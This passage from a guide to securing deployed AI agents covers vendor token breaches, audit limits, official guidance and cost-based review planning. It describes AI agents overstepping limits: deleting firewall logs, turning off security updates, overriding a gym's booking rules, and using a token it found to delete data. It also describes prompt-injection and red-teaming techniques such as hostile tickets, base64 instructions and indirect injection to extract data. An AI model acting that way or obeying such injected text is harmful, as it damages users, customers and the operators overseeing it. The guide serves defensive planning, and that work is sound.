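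Okta says many online services don't offer the control, and CyberScoop describes the setup as manual, often laborious work that requires input from every vendor in the chain. An attacker who had been inside Drift's AWS environment might also have found a way to send requests from an approved address.

Other customers lost less because they had connected Drift to fewer of their systems. Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. At Elastic, the breach exposed one email account through Drift Email and left Salesforce untouched. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. SpyCloud was also no longer a customer, but BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that the breach exposed SpyCloud's Salesforce records anyway, evidently because Drift still had access to them.

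These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, and a company that fared well has more reason to publish one. Still, all of them used Salesloft and would have received the same documents from it, so the quality of those documents can't explain why Cloudflare's data was stolen and Okta's wasn't.

### An employee's "Allow All" at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it announced that an attacker had read secrets belonging to some of its customers. The incident began at Context.ai, an AI vendor that Vercel had never hired.

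Context.ai released an office program for consumers, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, where it keeps its email and documents, apparently let employees grant outside programs such broad access.

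Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to about February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole login details. In March, the attacker entered Context.ai's AWS environment, took users' OAuth tokens, and used one to get into the Vercel employee's Google account. From there, according to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Vercel account and reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. These settings, which a program reads when it runs, often include database passwords and API keys.

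Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back. Trend Micro says this option was off by default, and the attacker appears to have read only unmarked variables. Vercel first identified a limited number of affected customers, then found a few more accounts.

Vercel's bulletin gives no date for the intrusion or its detection, so it is unclear how long Vercel took to notice. Context.ai found and stopped the intrusion into its own systems in March and closed the affected servers. It recognised that the attacker had probably taken tokens only on April 19, at least 19 days later, with information from Vercel. Closing the servers couldn't cancel a copied token, because Google decides whether to accept it.

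Trend Micro estimates that about two months passed between the malware infection and Vercel's announcement, a correction of the 22 months it first published. It also cites a Vercel customer who says OpenAI warned him on April 10, nine days before the announcement, that a key he had stored only at Vercel had leaked. One person's report doesn't establish when Vercel knew, but it suggests that a deployer should investigate any such warning immediately, even if the vendor has announced nothing.

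Even a thorough vendor review process might have missed Context.ai, because such reviews usually start when somebody wants to buy something, and an employee had only clicked a button.

### What audits, certificates and questionnaires examine

Salesloft has the documents that a careful customer would ask for. According to Salesloft's *Security & Compliance*, an outside firm audits Drift every year for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and the company holds an ISO 27001 certificate for its security programme. This describes the company now, and doesn't establish which documents were current in August 2025. But a vendor can have its customers' tokens stolen even when its audit report and certificate are valid.

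A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are always included, and those for other areas, such as availability and privacy, are optional. For a Type 1 report, the auditor examines whether the controls were well designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples to see whether the controls worked over a past period, usually three to 12 months. If a report covered 2024, a customer who read it in July 2025 would have learned nothing about an intrusion that began in March 2025.

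ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether the vendor has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, and reviews and improves its processes. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A vendor can satisfy the standard by having a sound process for testing its agent, but a customer can't learn from the certificate how the agent did in those tests. ISO 27001 works much the same way for information security in general.

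A customer can use a security questionnaire to ask about anything, including how the vendor stores tokens. But the vendor writes the answers, often nobody checks them, and they describe the vendor's security only at the time the form was filled in.

| Document | Who checks | Period | Does it cover the agent's behaviour? | Does it cover what the customer's token allows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accounting firm | One date | Not normally | Not normally |
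| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 past months | Not normally | Not normally; often listed as the customer's job |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | Usually three years, with yearly audits | The process for managing it, not the results | No |
| Questionnaire | Often nobody | The day of the answers | If the customer asks | If the customer asks |

The retailer can still learn useful things from a SOC 2 report by reading past the auditor's opinion. The system description shows whether the audit covered the product the retailer is buying. That matters with a company like Salesloft, which ran Drift and its main product in separate environments. The report also lists the tests that failed and the controls the vendor expects its customers to operate. If those customer controls include restricting the access granted to the vendor, the auditor has assumed that the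 retailer does this and hasn't tested it.

After several attacks through stolen tokens, Clari, which now shares its Trust Center with Salesloft, hired the security firm GuidePoint to assess its authentication and authorisation controls. For a vendor that will hold a token that gives access to the customer database, such an assessment is more relevant than a general certificate. The customer still has to check which systems GuidePoint examined and when.

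Vendors publish even less about how their agents behave. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card specific to the agent. The survey relied mainly on public information, so some developers may share test results only with customers. A retailer can ask for those results before signing a contract, when it has more leverage than it will afterwards.

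There is little good evidence on whether certification predicts fewer breaches. Simply comparing certified and uncertified vendors wouldn't settle the question. Certified vendors tend to be larger and hold more data, which attracts attackers, but they can also afford more security staff. They may also be more likely to detect and report a breach. A fair test would compare vendors of similar size with similar data, and count breaches found independently of the vendor. The Drift breach can't settle the question either, because one breach at a certified vendor doesn't show how many others the same controls protected.

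### What changes after the review

The postmark-mcp package reportedly had 15 clean releases before an update began copying users' emails to an outsider. A reviewer could have read every line of any of those releases and correctly approved it. The clean releases also gave users a reason to install the next one without checking it.

Pinning the package to a fixed version would have protected a deployer that ran it on its own computers. But the deployer then has to install security fixes deliberately. Someone who pinned an early version of mcp-server-git and forgot about it would still have all of that version's flaws. A pinned package therefore needs an owner who reads what changed in each release before accepting it.

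The retailer can't keep vendor-hosted software on a fixed version, or stop the vendor from changing its own suppliers. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new subprocessors (outside companies that handle data for it) for services that include Drift. One of them is another chatbot company. A customer that reviewed Drift in January would have assessed a different set of companies from the one involved by June.

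These changes also make it harder to find out who is affected by a breach. After the Drift thefts, Workday disconnected Drift and then checked which of its vendors used it. Sophos also checked its suppliers, and was still waiting for an answer from one of them when it published its notice.

### Suppliers that test agents

Companies that test agents need the same scrutiny as other vendors, because they run models with tools and sometimes tell them to attack a target. In 2026, a Meta model under test reached another company, and Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration. Blaming the partner doesn't help the affected company, and a certificate held by the partner wouldn't have shown how it set up that test.

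A retailer that hires testers can avoid most of this risk by providing its own test environment. It can fill a copy of its systems with invented customers, use credentials that work only in the copy, and replace the payment company's service with a program that imitates it. The environment should block every outside connection the test doesn't need, leaving open those it does, such as the one to the model.

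Before the model starts, the retailer can run a script inside the test environment that tries to reach the live database, the real payment company and an outside server the retailer owns. All three attempts should fail. The tester should rerun the script whenever the network settings change, and the retailer should know how to stop the whole test without waiting for the supplier to respond.

### What the deployer can enforce itself

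A vendor's audits and certificates are evidence of how likely the vendor is to lose a token. How much harm a lost token can cause depends on the access it grants, which the customer can often limit without the vendor's help.

The number of vendors matters as well. Suppose the retailer has 30 connected vendors, and each has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of losing its tokens in a given year. If breaches are independent, the formula for repeated attacks gives about a 45% chance of at least one theft a year. Choosing vendors more carefully, so that each one's risk fell to 1%, would reduce that chance to 26%. Leaving each vendor's risk at 2% but disconnecting 20 vendors the retailer no longer needed would reduce it to 18%. Real breaches aren't fully independent, since vendors share suppliers, but removing unused connections is still an easy first step.

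| Question | What only the vendor can show | What the deployer can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| How easily could someone steal the token? | How it stores tokens and which employees can reach them | Whether the vendor gets a token at all |
| What could a thief do with it? | Whether its product works with less access | The data, actions and network addresses that the token allows |
| Who would notice? | Activity inside its own systems | Alerts on requests made with the token |
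| Can the software change? | Notice of changes to a hosted service | A pinned version of anything it runs itself |
| How quickly would access end? | How soon it reports a breach | Revocation that its staff have practised |

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Suppose the retailer adds a chat agent like Drift to its website. If the agent only collects questions, its token needs permission to create tickets but not to read old ones. A thief could then flood the queue with junk tickets but couldn't copy the existing ones. Cloudflare recommends auditing every connected application to ensure it has only the access it needs, and never giving vendors administrator accounts. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, also tells its members to enforce least-privilege access.

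Where a service supports it, the token should also work only from the vendor's IP addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* notes that this restriction should be easier to apply to software than to people, because a vendor's servers usually connect from a fairly fixed range. The retailer can test the restriction by trying the token from one of its own laptops.

The retailer can also reduce the amount of data available to steal. After the breach, Cloudflare wrote scanning tools to find credentials in its support cases. The retailer could run a similar scan every night and remove any passwords and card numbers it finds before anyone copies them.

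The retailer should keep an inventory of tokens that records which vendor holds each one, who approved it, what it can read or change, when it was last used, and where to cancel it. The retailer needs to compile this from Google Workspace, the customer database and every other service that accepts tokens, because purchasing records would have omitted Context.ai. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that administrators could check whether anyone in their company had used it, which a retailer with an inventory could have done in a minute.

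A company can also require an administrator's approval before any outside program gets access to a work account. Someone has to answer these requests promptly, or some employees will move their work to personal accounts. The inventory also needs a date for removing each vendor's access, so that tokens don't keep working after a contract is cancelled.

The attacker who breached Cloudflare logged in more than four days before taking the support cases. An alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given staff time to act, while an alert on the export would have given them about three minutes. An hourly cap on how many records a vendor can export works even when no one is available to respond.

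Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its Salesforce connections every week. This is worthwhile, but it wouldn't reliably have prevented the theft. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the first login and the final export. An attacker who expected the replacement could have taken the data on the first day, and one still inside Drift's systems could have stolen the new token as well.

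Trend Micro notes that changing an employee's password doesn't necessarily cancel an OAuth token. In the Drift case, Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves in each service. The retailer should find out which kind of credential each of its integrations uses, and practice cancelling it, before an incident.

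In a rehearsal, someone announces at an inconvenient hour that a vendor's tokens have been stolen. The staff find and cancel every token the vendor holds, then try each one from another machine to confirm that it no longer works. They record how long this took and what stopped working, including whether customers could still open a ticket without the chat agent. They should also practise finding out what data was read with the vendor's token during the previous month. Trend Micro says Google keeps the relevant logs for six months by default on many plans, so the retailer could have no record of how a longer intrusion began.

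## How official guidance divides the work: the Five Eyes document of May 2026

The retailer can base its review plan on official guidance as well as on other companies' accidents. On May 1, 2026, six government cyber agencies published joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). They come from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers agents from the first design to daily operation.

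The agencies' strictest advice, given in the introduction, is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out the retailer's support agent, which reads customer records and pays out money. But much of the document deals with agents that could do serious damage, so a retailer that runs such an agent anyway can still use the rest of the guidance.

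### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. The last column below adds what a deployer could check in each case.

| Category | One of the agencies' examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, and approves payments with the agent's access. | What the agent's credentials allow |
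| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then reach account functions that should need a fresh check. | Whether the system checks permission at every call |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. | Whether the agent can change update settings |
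| Structure | Several agents keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until they strain the system, then accept one another's invented results. | Limits on repeated calls, and checks on what agents pass on |
| Accountability | A group of agents makes an error in a payment, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which agent caused it. | Whether one log covers all the agents |

These examples are hypothetical, and the categories overlap. Under behaviour, the agencies also describe an agent that installs software patches. An employee from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The model behaved badly, but the agencies point out that the deletion went through because the agent had permission to write almost anywhere. A reviewer who filed this risk under behaviour and tested only the model would miss the easier fix of narrowing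 the agent's permissions.

### What the agencies advise at each stage

The largest group of design-stage practices concerns identity. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a register of approved agents, and other systems should refuse any unlisted agent. Designers should also give different functions to separate agents and decide where a person can interrupt the work.

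The development practices mainly cover training and testing. The agencies recommend adversarial training, tests at different levels of autonomy, red-teaming in a sandbox, filters for prompt injection, and a way to return to an earlier working version. The retailer can't train its model, but it wrote its own harness, so it counts as a developer of the agent and most of the other practices apply to it.

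The agencies want a register of trusted third-party components and an allowlist of tools and their versions. They also refer buyers to CISA's advice on the software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. The agencies say tool descriptions should avoid persuasive language, because it makes agents more likely to choose a tool. They also say agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

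An organisation deploying an agent should give it little access and autonomy at first, and add more as the results justify doing so. An agent that is uncertain should stop and pass the matter to a person. Agents should run in an environment where they can't write to their own logs.

The document's longest list of recommendations covers operation. Operators should monitor the agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, issue credentials for privileged actions only when the agent needs them, and check authorisation again at each request. A person should approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

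### The practices sorted by part

The agencies list 108 practices under these stages but don't sort them by the part of the agent each one concerns. The tally below is this reference's own. Each bulleted practice counts once, under the part someone would have to change or test to carry it out. The permissions row includes identity, isolation and fixed limits on what the agent can do. The model row includes any test of the agent's behaviour. The last row contains practices that concern no single part, such as threat modelling and staff training. The tally leaves out the advice to researchers on future risks and an appendix of basic security measures.

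| Part | Design | Development | Third-party components | Deployment | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 32 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 23 |
| Model | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Human approval | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Prompts and other inputs | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Tools | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Vendor | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
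| General | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 23 | 11 | 23 | 37 | 108 |

The number of practices in a category doesn't measure the effort they take. Three of the 32 practices on permissions repeat the same idea, keeping an agent's access to a minimum, in slightly different words. The retailer could need a week to apply that idea across a customer database, but only an afternoon to write down who is legally responsible for the agent. The order of the rows also depends on how the practices are grouped. Combining human approval with monitoring would make a category of 31 practices, nearly as many as permissions, and another reader would place some of the 108 differently.

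The tally is more useful for finding where the guidance is thin. Only three practices concern the vendor, and they are about where a component came from and what it contains. None of the 11 practices on third-party components covers cancelling the access a customer has given a vendor, which Drift's customers had to do in a hurry. The four on tools barely cover testing a tool's code, which is where the flaws in mcp-server-git were. The agencies expect readers to use general security standards alongside the 108 practices, and those standards fill some of these gaps.

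### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP's list for language-model applications has a counterpart for agents. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for agents, OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* and a summary by the security company Straiker give the names of most of the entries:

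- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents

The Five Eyes agencies put five of these topics (tool misuse, supply chain, communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents) into one category, structural risk. A retailer that split ten days of review equally among the categories would spend two days on these topics under the agencies' scheme and five under OWASP's. Neither publisher suggests such a split, but deployers do turn lists like these into work plans, and the time each topic received would depend on how the list grouped them.

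TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as built from real incidents, and NeuralTrust adds that every entry is backed by a documented incident. This is good reason to believe each failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often each one does, for the same reasons that the incident registry can't be used to rank components.

OWASP also proposes a principle called least agency. Aikido, another security vendor, explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. It limits what the agent may do without asking, within the access that least privilege allows. The retailer might let its agent look up any parcel by itself but only propose a replacement order, even though the same credential would let it place the order.

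### "The model is never the control"

In September 2026, AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance that is blunter than the agencies'. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises it. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS write, "The model is never the control." If a user isn't allowed to see a record, the database should withhold it before the model receives any data, because telling the model in the prompt not to reveal the record isn't enough.

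Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny for tool calls the most critical design pattern in agent security. Under default-deny, a program called a policy engine checks each function call before it runs and refuses any call that no rule allows. The retailer's rules might allow `find_orders` for the customer who opened the ticket, `issue_refund` up to the price paid, and `send_email` to the address on file. If a hostile ticket makes the model call `update_contact` to replace Dana's address, the engine refuses the call because no rule allows it. Like an allowlist for arguments, the rules work even if nobody foresaw the attack. A newly connected tool also stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it.

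A policy engine can check only the actions that pass through it. At PocketOS, the coding agent found a token in a file and sent the deletion request directly to Railway. A policy engine would have helped if it had examined every outgoing request, but not if it had checked only a list of named tools while the agent could run commands freely. A rule that allows "run a command" allows nearly everything. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* therefore recommends a "security box" that every interaction between the agent and the outside world must pass through. AWS sells such a box and so benefits from this advice, but the prompt-injection experiments support the advice for any limit that somebody can state exactly.

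### Where the model still decides

The word "never" is too strong for agents that need broad access to do their work. Suppose the support agent receives 100 refund requests a month, each for $48, from customers whose parcels did arrive. The policy engine will allow all 100 refunds, because each is for the right customer and within the price paid. With these invented figures, the retailer loses $960 a month if the model grants 20% of the requests and $96 if it grants 2%. The permissions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model, its instructions and the evidence its tools provide.

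For some users, the model is nearly the only control they have. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. No attacker was involved. The gym could have prevented this with ordinary code that rejects early bookings and blocks changes to other customers' places. The user couldn't add that code and could only have chosen a better-behaved assistant or approved each step.

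AWS's own account is also milder than the slogan. AWS calls external controls the starting point, adds filters that use small AI models, and expects that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed limits. It recommends giving an agent more autonomy over one type of operation when records show that its recommendations keep matching people's decisions, so the deployer decides how far to loosen the other controls based on the model's measured behaviour.

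The retailer could collect such records by having the agent recommend refunds while supervisors decide. For at least a sample of tickets, the supervisors would have to decide before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise they might approve whatever the agent recommends, and even a bad model would match their decisions.

The Five Eyes agencies rely on models where Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule would forbid it. They suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy, and that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same hostile ticket, one injection may work on all of them. A second agent is still useful for catching random mistakes, such as typing 480 instead of 48. For high-stakes actions, the agencies require a person's approval as well.

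A more defensible version of the slogan would be that a deployer shouldn't rely on the model to enforce any limit that code can enforce. Choosing and testing the model still matters for decisions within those limits, and a support agent makes many of them.

### NIST's unfinished overlays and standards

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and a control overlay adapts it to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents would give the retailer something more exact to check than a list of recommended practices.

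As of early December 2026, NIST had not published an overlay for AI agents, so vendors could not yet truthfully claim to meet one. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST had released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still proposed use cases. (NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

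NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is broader and also at an early stage. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists March and April deadlines for comments on agent security and identity. A slide by Schlenoff, a keynote speaker at a 2026 ANSI summit, states that no consensus standards for agents exist yet. It is unclear whether the initiative had finished any guideline by December.

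### Constant human oversight

MeriTalk (2026) reported that US officials disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection argued that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He favored having agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

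They may disagree less than it seems, because Phogat didn't define "the loop". A person who can stop an agent at any time is involved differently from one who approves each function call. If the retailer handles 1,000 tickets a day with three function calls each, and each approval takes 20 seconds, its supervisors would spend nearly 17 hours a day approving calls. If they approve only 20 large refunds a day and spend two minutes on each, they would need 40 minutes and have time to read the requests.

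The written guidance mostly supports the second approach. The Five Eyes agencies ask for human approval of actions where an error would have serious consequences, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, regardless of the system's confidence, and let low-impact ones run. AWS warns that too many requests lead reviewers to approve them by reflex, which is consistent with the tests in which people let most dangerous commands through. Rojas's alternative also has a weakness, because a report made after a permanent deletion comes too late to prevent it.

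### What the documents leave to the deployer

The agencies, AWS and SANS agree that an agent should have its own identity and minimal access, that people should approve high-impact actions, and that the agent shouldn't be able to edit its logs. The publishers have partly learned from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that these practices work than independent agreement would be. The agencies refer readers to OWASP and NIST, and AWS developed its four principles in a response to NIST. The agencies report no tests of how much harm their practices prevent. The publishers agree less on whether to deploy agents at all. AWS considers the benefits clearly greater than the risks in many fields, while the agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks for now.

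None of these publishers says how much effort each part deserves, and the agencies don't attach hours, costs or priorities to the 108 practices. Rittenhouse and Johnson do single out default-deny, and they give one length of time, at least 30 days to collect data on an agent's normal behaviour before anyone tunes the alerts. This waiting period affects the order of the retailer's work because, as Help Net Security notes, the riskiest agents are running while the data comes in. The alerts will miss a lot during that month, so the limits on tools and data have to be in place before the agent starts.

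## Dividing thirty days of review: a worked example

Official guidance doesn't specify how many hours to spend on each part of the agent, so the retailer has to decide for itself. Suppose it has thirty working days to review the support agent before launch. It can estimate how much loss a day of work on each possible measure would prevent, and start with the measure that prevents the most. All the numbers in this example are invented, so a deployer can copy the method but should use its own figures.

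### Putting a price on each path to harm

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend starting with the damage that could occur and working backwards to how somebody could cause it. They say this approach is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques, though they publish no comparison. They describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team also plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident, so the retailer's list should include honest mistakes.

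The retailer lists three paths:

- **Path A, injected tickets.** Attackers send 200 tickets with hidden instructions each year. The model obeys 0.5% of them, or about one a year. Each success costs $200,000, because the agent can email out the whole customer table.
- **Path B, mistaken bulk refunds.** Four times a year, an employee asks the agent to refund everyone affected by a delivery problem, and it also refunds customers whose parcels arrived. Each mistake costs $10,000. Nobody has to approve these refunds, because each one is below $200.
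- **Path C, a vendor breach.** There is a 2% chance each year that a thief steals the token held by the retailer's chat vendor. The token gives access to every support case as well as the customer table, so a theft costs $1 million.

The expected yearly loss on each path is

$$n \times p \times H$$

where $n$ is the number of events a year, $p$ is the chance that an event does harm, and $H$ is the loss when it does. This gives $200,000 for path A, $40,000 for path B and $20,000 for path C, or $260,000 in total. The 0.5% resembles the rates of the strongest models in the public competitions, but nobody has measured it on this agent.

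For path A, the retailer sets $H$ to the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow. This follows Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output.

The retailer then lists measures that would reduce each loss, and the days each would take, including any changes to the code.

| Path | Measure | Effect | Days | Saved per day if done first |
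|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limit queries to the ticket's customer | Loss per success falls to $500 | 3 | $66,500 |
| A | Choose a more robust model | Success rate falls to 0.1% | 8 | $20,000 |
| A | Red-team the agent and fix what fails | Success rate halves | 10 | $10,000 |
| B | Cap the agent's refunds at $100 per request | Loss per mistake falls to $100 | 2 | $19,800 |
| C | Narrow the vendor's token | Loss per theft falls to $50,000 | 2 | $9,500 |
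| C | Send the vendor a questionnaire | Chance of theft falls to 1.8% | 5 | $400 |

The cap applies to the total for one request from an employee or customer, not to each refund. Employees handle anything larger without the agent. If that work takes 25 hours a year at $40 an hour, the retailer should subtract $1,000 from the yearly saving, which hardly changes the result here.

### The first seven days

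The query limit saves the most per day, so the retailer starts with it. After three days, the expected loss on path A has fallen from $200,000 to $500.

The retailer now has to recalculate, because the other measures on path A have lost most of their value. A more robust model would reduce the remaining $500 to $100, which saves $50 per day of work, down from $20,000. Red-teaming would save $25 per day, down from $10,000. The refund cap therefore comes next, followed by the vendor's token.

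| After | Measure completed | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | None | $260,000 |
| Day 3 | Query limit | $60,500 |
| Day 5 | Refund cap | $20,900 |
| Day 7 | Narrower token | $1,900 |

Seven days of work remove about 99% of the estimated loss. If the retailer had followed the original ranking without recalculating, it would have spent 18 days on the model and red-teaming, saving $450 a year, before it narrowed the token's scope.

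The savings attributed to a measure also depend on when the retailer carries it out. If it had chosen the new model first, the expected loss would have fallen by $160,000, and the model would have looked like a great success. The query limit would then have looked much less important, although it could have achieved nearly all of that reduction in three days.

This method can fail when two measures only work together. Suppose the supervisors' assistant could leak data through images and through links. Blocking only one of these saves nothing if the attacker can switch to the other. Each measure therefore looks worthless when assessed separately, so the retailer should estimate their combined benefit.

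### The other 23 days

The three remaining measures would take exactly 23 days and together save $550 a year, so the retailer should look for a better use of that time.

The estimates assume that the query limit works. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the retailer still faces an expected loss of almost $20,000 a year that doesn't appear in its table. A two-day test that would reveal the failure is worth about $10,000 a day, slightly more than narrowing the vendor's token. So the retailer should test the query limit as soon as it builds it, and the other two limits when they are ready.

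I would divide the 23 days into roughly six for verifying the limits, nine for reviewing interfaces and eight for finding paths that aren't on the list.

**Verifying the limits.** The test has to use the deployed agent and its real credentials. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott suggests asking vendors to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data it doesn't need for its task. The system may prevent the access or only report it afterwards. Scott's company sells data access controls, but his question is also useful for testing the retailer's own system. If a request for another customer's orders succeeds, the query limit has failed, even if the request triggers an alert.

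The tester should also look for ways around each limit. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent ran commands. Cursor automatically approved commands on its allowlist, such as `git branch`, which could then deliver the attacker's payload. A tester who only checked that Cursor rejected forbidden commands would have missed this flaw.

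**Reviewing interfaces.** The retailer can follow the eight steps for tools, starting with software that handles files from strangers. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, in an AI application that processed videos. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the application send requests to internal systems. The developers updated the library and isolated it from the network. If the retailer's customers can attach videos of damaged goods, its agent may have a similar weakness that prompt tests would not reveal.

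Red-teaming is worth much more than the $25 a day in the calculation, which counts only a lower success rate on path A, because testers may also find a path that the calculation leaves out. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data.

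The testers should match their attacks to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a large model may follow instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text, while a small model may be unable to decode them. Testing the small model with such attacks would probably waste time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend trying simple handwritten attacks before methods that need heavy computation, because real attackers are more likely to use the simple ones.

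Whenever the retailer finds a new path, it should add the path to the list and recalculate. Suppose the agent tells customers that a recalled kettle is safe to use. None of the three limits helps, because the agent doesn't need a tool to give bad advice. If the retailer estimates the loss at $30,000 a year, and two days of work to have code insert the recall notice would prevent most of it, the fix saves nearly $15,000 a year per day of work. That puts it at the top of the list.

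### When another day stops being worth it

Economists have a standard rule for deciding when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, apply it to security. They call the probability of an attack $t$, the probability that it succeeds $v$, and the resulting loss $\lambda$, and they write $L = t\lambda$. If a firm spends $z$ dollars on protection, the probability of success falls from $v$ to $S(z,v)$. The net benefit is

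$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the previous one, so the firm should stop spending when one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a day of review costs the retailer $800. The query limit, refund cap and narrower token are all easily worth that cost. Once the query limit is in place, making the model more robust would take eight days and save $50 a year for each day of work, so it isn't worth doing even if the retailer counts three years of savings.

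Gordon and Loeb also show that a firm shouldn't necessarily spend the most on its most vulnerable information. They use two formulas for $S(z,v)$, and in one of them, protection becomes extremely expensive as $v$ approaches 1. In an example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when $v$ is between about 0.1 and 0.7. The firm should judge spending by how much it reduces the expected loss, so prompt injection's first place on OWASP's list doesn't necessarily mean the retailer should spend its first day of review there.

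The model is best known for its limit on spending. Under both formulas, a firm should spend at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the additional protection. The University of Maryland (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, presents this as a general guide. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to many other formulas.

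However, the proof assumes that firms can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost, and review measures often don't work that way. Half a query limit may protect nothing, and a $900 fix that removes a certain loss of $1,000 is worth buying even though it costs 90% of the loss. The ceiling wouldn't affect the retailer anyway, since thirty days of review cost $24,000, which is less than 37% of $260,000 (about $96,000).

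A more important difference for deployers is that Gordon and Loeb hold $t$ and $\lambda$ fixed for simplicity, so a firm in their model can only reduce $v$. All three of the retailer's best measures reduce the loss after something has gone wrong. A deployer who followed Gordon and Loeb literally would compare the new model, the red-teaming and the questionnaire, and leave out everything the retailer did in its first seven days. The stopping rule still works for measures that reduce $\lambda$.

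The model also leaves out losses large enough to be catastrophic. If a $1 million breach would bankrupt the retailer, the retailer should narrow the vendor's token on the first two days, even though two other measures save more per day on average.

### An agent that needs the whole mailbox

For some agents, the deployer can't reduce the loss much without making the agent useless. Suppose the retailer's purchasing director wants an assistant that reads her entire mailbox and answers suppliers, including ones she has never dealt with. Its answers must draw on emails from several correspondents, so the retailer can't limit the search to emails from the person who wrote the latest message.

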